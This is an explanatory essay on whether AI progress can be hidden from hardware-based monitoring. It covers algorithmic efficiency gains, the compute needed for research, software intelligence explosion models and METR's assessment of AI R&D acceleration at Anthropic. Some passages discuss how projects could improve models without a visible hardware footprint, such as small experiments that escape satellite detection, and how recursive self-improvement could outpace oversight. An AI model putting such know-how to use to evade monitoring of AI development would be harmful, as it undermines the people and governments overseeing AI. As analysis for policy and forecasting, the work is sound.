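These were very small models, and Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large ones. A small model has little capacity, so junk text crowds out useful text, whereas a large model can absorb both. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large run has to reuse it many times. Forethought cites a paper that concludes it is best not to filter at all when there is enough compute. Patel and Han still think work on recipes mattered, mainly because it kept ever larger runs stable, which a small-scale test can't measure.

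None of these changes would show up in satellite images or power bills. Only mixture-of-experts models make a physical demand, because all their parameters have to be kept in memory and data has to move quickly between chips. A project whose chips have little memory or slow connections may gain less from them.

### Savings that move chips to other work

Until late 2024, post-training usually took about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining. Developers then learned to scale up one form of it, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is how developers make reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that a developer can now get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though this figure is rough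 and varies between benchmarks.

Much of the work in this kind of training consists of running the model, so chips that would have been used for pretraining generate attempts instead. The building draws about as much power as before, so an outside observer would see little change. It is uncertain whether small projects benefit equally. A model has to succeed occasionally for training to have any successes to reinforce, and Forethought cites several studies in which small models levelled off well below larger ones. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with FLOP.

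Synthetic data also shifts where the computing happens. A large model writes training text for a smaller one, whose own training run then appears to need very little compute. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's training compute should include the compute that went into the large model, and the question is unsettled.

Tools and scaffolding are the software around a model that lets it run code, search files, keep notes and try again after a mistake. They take little compute to build, so monitoring compute does not reveal their development, and their use shows up only as extra inference. The amount of extra training compute that would produce the same improvement is poorly known. Gundlach and colleagues leave out tools and scaffolding, but suggest that they too may bring larger gains at larger scale.

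The last way to get more from the same model is to let it reason longer on each task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares this to giving employees more time for a task instead of more years of training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on its narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the compute budget per task, and that models solved around 8% of the tasks only at higher budgets.

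Extra reasoning can substitute for training compute, but only up to a point, and it takes much more inference. Ruiloba Portilla looked at how many tokens models needed to score 70% on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. Those with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,000, about 14 times as many. He estimates overall that a tenfold saving in training requires about 25 times the inference, while an earlier analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson gave 10 to 100 times. In every half-year he examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, likewise sees some reason to think that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any expense.

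That ceiling may be rising. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving with far more compute per task than they used in training. Cost is another limit, because a developer can spread the cost of training over all later use but pays for long reasoning every time (Redwood Research, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, 2026). Outsiders are more likely to notice long reasoning when many people use it. A single hard task keeps a few chips busy for a while, but a company that offers long reasoning to millions of users has to take chips away from training or buy more, and outsiders can see the new chips.

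### Do the gains survive at small scale?

An improvement that works only in very large runs is of little use to a project with few chips. Sanderson's team at the University of Chicago divides improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt until runs are large. The team tested five methods on two small versions of GPT-2. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of full training, and the team counted how many steps a model with the new method needed to match the unmodified model.

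| Method | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode the order of the tokens | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

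Josephson (2025) summarised the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter. He contrasts a combined gain of about 3.5× from compute-independent methods with 10× to 50× or more from compute-dependent advances, and attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to the latter. The experiments support a weaker conclusion. The 3.5× gain holds only for the smaller model and falls to 1.8× for the larger one, so the gain from compute-independent methods also seems to depend on scale, shrinking as the model grows. The two compute-dependent methods tested never beat the unmodified model, and the team did not test mixture-of-experts. The 10× to 50× figure comes from published results, chiefly the Transformer's performance on translation in 2017.

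Gundlach and colleagues tested the Transformer itself. They compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another, by training both at a range of sizes and fitting this curve to the results:

loss − 1.9 = k × C^(−α)

Here the loss is the model's prediction error, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The constant k differs between designs, and α sets how fast extra compute reduces the error. They found α = 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows how the Transformer's advantage grows with the compute C of the LSTM it has to match:

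gain ∝ C^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the advantage. On the fitted curves, it is about 8× for an LSTM run of roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP and 29× for one just under 10¹⁸. Extrapolating the curves gives about 77× at the compute budgets of 2017 and 352× at the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP typical of 2023.

Multiplying this by the 3.7× from the Chinchilla rule and by 2.6× for everything else, including mixture-of-experts, gives about 3,360×. The two scale-dependent improvements make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts equally. The long extrapolation makes the total very uncertain. If the difference between the two values of α were a quarter larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even if the curves still matched the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has tuned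 large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap between them.

The experiments also show why an analyst shouldn't multiply separately measured gains. Reverting four later refinements of the Transformer one at a time suggested a combined gain of 3.55×, but reverting all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33×. Swapping out one component alone causes a larger loss when researchers have tuned the components to work together.

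### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of a project that achieved more with less computing power. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours, an extension to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Meta used about 11 times as many GPU-hours, 30.84 million on H100s, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse.

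Most of this gap comes from the number of parameters each model used per token. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so it used all 405 billion parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 used about 37 billion, also a ratio of 11 to 1. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked DeepSeek's figure against standard scaling formulas and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10% below the hours the company reported. The formulas don't predict how good the model should be, but they make the reported figure believable. The reported hours imply that each chip ran at nearly 30% of its peak 16-bit speed, which is normal for pretraining.

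The comparison is incomplete because DeepSeek's figures exclude earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Such work can take a lot of computing power. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, describes a test of four learning rates, a setting for how strongly each training step changes the model. Each rate was tested on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, so the whole test took about 37,000 GPU-hours, seven times what DeepSeek lists for all of V3's post-training. The comparison also makes DeepSeek's improvement look larger because Llama 3.1 405B was inefficient for its time. The two companies also used different data, and some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures altogether.

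DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for pretraining and finished in under two months. Servers for that many H100s draw about 2.6 megawatts, too little to stand out among ordinary data centres. But the project was large compared with the experiments above. According to Josephson, the most important methods in DeepSeek-V3 were compute-dependent, and a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is large enough to benefit from them.

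### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks, such as coding and search, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would give the same overall performance, reducing the cost of the final training run from $202 million to $22 million.

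OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because reinforcement learning on a large model needs many experiments and a lot of carefully made problems, and because it was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI also thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute, including experiments, than developing GPT-4.5. Press projections put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. In this case, OpenAI shifted chips from one very large run to many smaller ones and used more chips overall.

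Savings of this kind run out. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months, and any further increase would then take as much compute as a larger pretraining run. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected that this pace could not last much more than a year and that GPT-6 would again need more training compute.

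### What a project with frozen hardware can still collect

A project with a fixed number of chips has limited compute each month, but it can still make its largest training run bigger by running it for longer or giving it a larger share of the chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes the analyst Josh You's estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. Josh You calls that irresponsible for a company that also has to serve customers and run experiments, but a state in a hurry might do it anyway. If final training runs take a twentieth of a project's compute, as OpenAI's may have done, diverting everything else to them would raise C at most twentyfold, and the project could do this only once.

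The project can also keep improving its data, post-training and scaffolding, and it can reduce the time its chips spend waiting, until they approach their peak speed. It can adopt scale-dependent improvements too, if its runs are already large enough. If a future architecture improved on the Transformer as steeply as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, a project with runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would gain about seven times as much from it as one with runs of 10²². A project that adds no chips would miss the later growth of that advantage, which comes only with larger runs.

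Forethought estimates how much that growth has contributed to efficiency, using an earlier version of Gundlach's results with higher totals. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400× along the actual path of growing compute, but would have risen only 155× at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, progress at fixed compute was about half as fast, and nearly all of it came from the Transformer. This may not extrapolate well, according to the same article, because each new scale may make new methods worth finding. A project that expanded quickly and then stopped could still have many of them to discover at its current size.

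How much a project can still gain on the same chips depends mostly on how far its methods lag behind the best ones. A project still training dense models with little reinforcement learning could plausibly gain tenfold or more, since DeepSeek and OpenAI each made savings of about that size with methods that others can now copy. A project that already uses every published method has to find new ones, and the experiments to find them use part of the same fixed supply of chips.

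## How much computing does the research itself need?

A project can hide its algorithmic gains only if it can find them without much hardware. Researchers usually have to train models with both the old and new design or training recipe to learn whether the new one is better. If small models are enough for this, the work is hard to detect among everything else running in ordinary data centres. If the tests have to be nearly as large as the final training run, the search for better algorithms needs its own large stock of chips, and a project that stops adding chips should find improvements more and more slowly.

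Companies' use of computing power suggests that research needs a lot of it. OpenAI's final training runs took under a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024, and the rest went to things like experiments and models it never released. But a company that already has the chips will use them, so its usage doesn't show how little would have been enough.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

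In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations that developers have adopted, using the reports on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their three direct predecessors. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it and estimated the total FLOP for all the models its researchers had trained. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of their hardware.

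The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Eight H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed would finish that work in under six hours. The entry that used the most computing, a 2024 method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took nearly 10,000 times as much as the Transformer. Nine of the 36 entries took almost no FLOP. Most of these nine spread a calculation over many chips without changing its result, so researchers only had to run a few training steps to see whether it was faster. These tests still needed a lot of hardware, and the largest ran on the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

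Among the innovations that took significant compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold each year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware roughly doubled each year, but chip performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on computing. A cap at the compute that trained GPT-2, about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap at the speed of eight H100s. Eight H100s running at a quarter of peak speed perform 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in twelve days. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

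The half that fits under the cap is mostly older innovations, though. All eight from 2024 in Barnett's table exceed the GPT-2 budget, seven of them by a factor of 30 or more. The hardware result is also weaker than it looks, because he could find the hardware's speed for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Ten of the other 13 took more than 10²² FLOP, which would keep eight H100s busy for about two months or longer.

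If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects the median innovation to need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and, excluding innovations that take almost no FLOP, about 10²⁴ FLOP. A laboratory with eight chips could then develop few of the new methods. But 1,000 H100s running at a quarter of peak speed could do 10²⁴ FLOP in under seven weeks. With their servers, they draw little more than a megawatt, so an analyst looking for cooling towers in satellite images would probably miss them.

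### What the count leaves out

The estimates cover only the experiments in the published papers, and researchers rarely publish their failures. Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. Nobody knows how many experiments failed for each success, so the true total could be several times higher or far more than that. The same work might still have required less compute than his figures, because researchers short of chips could run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

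Barnett also leaves out most of the later work that checks whether a method still helps in a large model. That work can take more computing than the discovery did. Choosing among four learning rates for one model, Olmo 3, took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP if the chips performed like H100s at a quarter of peak. Of the 36 innovations, 25 each took less computing than that.

Small tests can also mislead researchers. From published results, Sanderson and colleagues estimate that sparse attention reduces the computing needed by a factor of 4.8 to 7, mainly on long texts. In their own small tests, it never beat the unmodified model. A laboratory that could run only such tests would probably have dropped it. The Transformer's benefits, by contrast, were clear in experiments that fitted on one machine. Sanderson and colleagues point out that researchers may often first identify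 a method in small experiments, even if most of its benefit comes at larger scale.

Barnett's study has two more gaps that matter for monitoring. He studied open models, so he couldn't include methods that the leading companies keep secret, and he left out post-training. Post-training experiments may now need more computing than when he wrote, because developers have scaled up reinforcement learning.

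### If progress follows compute

Barnett's results imply that a project with little hardware could still find many improvements. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption. Their model describes the growth of algorithmic efficiency, A, with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt = constant × X^λ × A^(1 − β)

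The left side is the speed at which A is rising, and X is the compute that a developer spends on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiment compute speeds up research, and β sets how quickly further proportional gains get harder to find as A rises. When X has been growing at a steady rate for long enough, the equation settles into a simple relationship:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of X

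So if experiment compute grows half as fast, so does algorithmic efficiency.

This model measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute OpenAI used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. If both trends are steady and A follows experiment compute, the growth of the time horizon must be proportional to the growth of compute. According to press reports, OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that systems able to do month-long tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

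Under this model, a project whose hardware stops growing would keep improving, but much more slowly. Suppose β is 1 and A has been growing 3.5-fold a year, the rate the model implies for recent years. After a hardware freeze, A would rise by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. It would be 2.25 times its value at the freeze after one year and about 4.8 times after three, compared with 43 times after three years on the old trend.

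The main equation in Whitfill and colleagues' model has no term for researchers. Adding a million AI systems as researchers would not speed up progress in the model, so it rules out runaway growth from software alone by assumption. They acknowledge this and claim accuracy only while compute is the main constraint. In an appendix, they add human staff to the equation. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, but the staff are still people, whose numbers do not rise when the algorithms improve.

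The evidence for the model is thin. Whitfill and colleagues checked two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with the same methods at several sizes. The time horizon rose with training compute along similar lines in both, as the model predicts. This supports the part of the model that turns compute into capability, but the check doesn't test whether better algorithms come from experiments or from researchers. Compute and staff both grew throughout the period, so the historical trend can't separate their effects either. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, said money had never been the problem but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

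### When AI systems do the research

The case for fast progress on fixed hardware assumes that AI systems will take over the research. A more efficient algorithm would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, to look for the next improvement, whereas today better algorithms don't produce more researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use "software intelligence explosion" to mean that this loop makes progress faster and faster without new hardware. They estimate that the compute needed to train a leading model could already run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

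Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first. In an example from Eth and Davidson, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18. The doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing even though the number of researchers grows. Now suppose the second doubling needs only three papers and each later one needs 1.5 times as many as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months, though real progress would hit physical limits first.

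The dividing line comes when each doubling of efficiency needs exactly twice as much research as the last. Eth and Davidson express this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer. If r is 3, each takes 37% less time, and progress accelerates. Even the first case could be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

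Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1. The estimate they rely on most, from image recognition, is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for computer chess, a less relevant case, is 0.8. These figures compare gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers, but the researchers were also getting more compute over those years. If some of the gains came from that compute, the figures overstate how much researchers could achieve on fixed hardware.

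In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If anything like this happened, it would soon be hard to judge what a leading developer's models could do from the chips it owned. Eth and Davidson think governments would then have to follow the companies' research and evaluate the strongest models the companies use internally.

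### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For AI research, σ is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute can largely replace each other, and adding many AI researchers could keep speeding up progress with a fixed number of chips. If σ is below 1, research needs both, and beyond some point extra researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish.

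In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that with σ above 1, the loop accelerates if returns to research are high enough, which is the same test as r above 1. With σ below 1, it accelerates only if improvements become so much easier to find as algorithms get better that human researchers alone would eventually have set off an explosion. They consider this condition fairly implausible.

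They then estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of about 2.6, which makes compute and researchers look like strong substitutes. But the companies also trained much larger models. If an experiment is informative only when it is close in size to the leading models, each useful experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, they get a σ of about zero, which implies that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

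The data are too weak to show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The estimates of research compute assume that every laboratory always spent a third as much on research as on training. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

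The value of σ matters because it sets a ceiling. In the standard formula, with equal weight on labour and compute, an unlimited supply of researchers can speed up progress on fixed chips by at most a factor of

2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

when σ is below 1. With σ at 0.83 the ceiling is 32 times the present speed. Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up to five or six times. Estimates from other parts of the economy give anything from 2 to about 100.

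In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues in reply that figures from factories are a weak guide to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers might become smarter and faster as well. He finds low ceilings hard to believe, since very able researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the bad ones early. Some routes, such as building better scaffolding, may need few large experiments.

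Davidson's most important reply is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. A sceptic can answer that the leading models grow by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson responds that this number has fallen sharply over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

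Barnett's data give this some support. The compute behind each new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that training compute has grown four- to five-fold a year since 2010, so the experiments in the original papers shrank by about half each year relative to the leading models. Because Barnett mostly left out the later checks at scale, the data show that small experiments were enough to find new methods, but not whether they were enough to make those methods work.

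Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that an explosion happens despite the limits on compute. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year on unchanged hardware. He thinks the limits would probably matter little at first but could slow progress after software had improved by a few factors of ten. Tadepalli's simulations, in which faster efficiency progress often set off an acceleration, don't test the effect of these limits. They cover only whether AI labour can replace human labour, and leave out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

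### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR and his co-authors put rough numbers on the loop as it then stood. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms

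The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The team puts both at about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. For the last quantity it uses 6.5, which comes from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

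To see how close the companies were to the threshold, the team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers estimated that its models made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The team thinks the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and that the loop was therefore below the threshold over this period but has been getting stronger.

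This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and just as much on the productivity figure. If algorithmic efficiency grew faster than about sevenfold a year, a gain of 9% a point would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, and Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold. If AI had only doubled researchers' output, the gain would be about 4% a point, and algorithms would have to improve roughly 50-fold a year for the acceleration to sustain itself.

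The calculation treats progress as a single quantity, so it misses some of the ways progress could stall. Tuning software to a chip can't push it past its peak speed, and better algorithms may help only in larger training runs, as was true of most past ones. The team suggests that this need for scale may partly reflect what researchers were looking for, since developers with growing budgets had little reason to search for methods that suit small runs. A project with fixed hardware would have a strong reason to search for them.

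There is some direct evidence on how AI agents do research when given more compute. In July 2026, METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people have competed for some time. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people kept finding more at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain. This suggests that current agents soon run out of easy ideas. Running agents also takes compute, which on fixed hardware would have to come out of experiments or training. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

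METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from August 2025, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, how likely effective compute was to grow at three times its recent pace over some two-year period before 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When told to assume that AI systems could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert gave 20.5% and the median superforecaster 18%. With so few participants, these numbers are only suggestive. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much and that post-training was the most likely source of any rapid gain.

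## Has progress already sped up without a matching rise in training compute?

If AI systems were already speeding up AI research, a developer's models would improve faster even if its training runs grew no faster than before. Outsiders had little way to check this until autumn 2026, when Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

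### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used for different kinds of training, and past records of how efficient Anthropic's pretraining and reinforcement learning had become. They also had records of headcount, how much code staff produced, spending on AI agents, and the company's own surveys and forecasts. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics.

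In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The researchers could still state their main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. They acknowledge that much of this material has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on their judgement more than is ideal.

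ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions match his own. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so a finding of rapid progress did not obviously hurt it, but METR decided what it concluded.

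### Twice the old rate on one index

The public evidence centres on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By that estimate, the models gained about as much in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

METR's broader judgement, which includes the hidden evidence, again puts the rate of progress in October 2026 at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. The researchers would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They had thought a large acceleration unlikely because, given diminishing returns and a dependence on growing compute, other inputs would have had to grow remarkably to produce one. By the end, most people on the project believed it had happened, though some disagreement remained.

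The confidence interval doesn't account for the choices METR made in its analysis. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and the result depends heavily on which models are included. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished between July and October 2026.

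In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the public models alone could still fit the claim that Anthropic made one big jump in spring 2026 and otherwise kept to its old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart several ways and was less sure how to read it. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate of 29 points a year. They may be versions of the same underlying models as the public ones, in which case they add less independent evidence than their number suggests. dprkay found that a jump in the spring followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

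When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The researchers suggest that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The first explanation would make the 1.9 less trustworthy and the second would make it more so, but the public evidence does not settle which is right.

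The index also consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress may be slower on research problems with no clear answer. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case almost any later rate would look like an acceleration. METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates rose further in the most recent data, and scores on the index have at times grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

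### Training compute, research compute and AI help

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, but it was still growing. Larger training runs therefore still made their usual contribution to Anthropic's progress, and the assessment does not show what a company could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration now comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If that is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The researchers think other causes played a large role in late 2025. Staff told them that AI mostly works as an assistant and makes few important contributions by itself, though there are signs that this will change soon.

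The more direct evidence of AI's contribution is hard to interpret. In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

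Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all implied that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree.

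Doubling researchers' output would not by itself double the pace of progress, because engineering is only part of what researchers do, finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments, and those algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of all progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, puts the overall speed-up at only 1.2×.

Compute for experiments is also the basis of the most specific objection to METR's 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has written widely on AI timelines:

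speed of software progress = constant × L^0.55 × R^0.45

L is the effective amount of research labour, by people and AI together, and R is the compute available for research. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and R stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. But researchers who think of and code experiments twice as fast also make research compute more valuable, which gives a company reason to buy more of it. If Anthropic doubled R as well, the pace would rise by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, doubling it overall. Without more research compute, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

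On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the effect and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80% and attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to additional research compute. The other 20% is unexplained. He notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute. METR reported no sign of a shortage of compute for experiments in the next twelve months, but a company that was buying or reassigning chips quickly enough would also show no shortage. One researcher METR interviewed said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks, because writing code no longer was one.

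Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. His split assumes that each additional chip costs the company the same, but in practice it may have to take chips from training or from customers. He calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of more compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. The share could also be higher if Anthropic had been slow to move chips, but he finds that hard to believe because allocating compute is such an important decision for the company. Anthropic's own figures for research compute would answer the question, but the public version of METR's report does not contain them.

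If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration did have a hardware footprint.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, had already started an argument about whether progress was speeding up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the model was far ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model two months earlier, had a METR time horizon of about 12 hours. The analysis extrapolated from Anthropic's index to estimate 87 hours for Mythos Preview.

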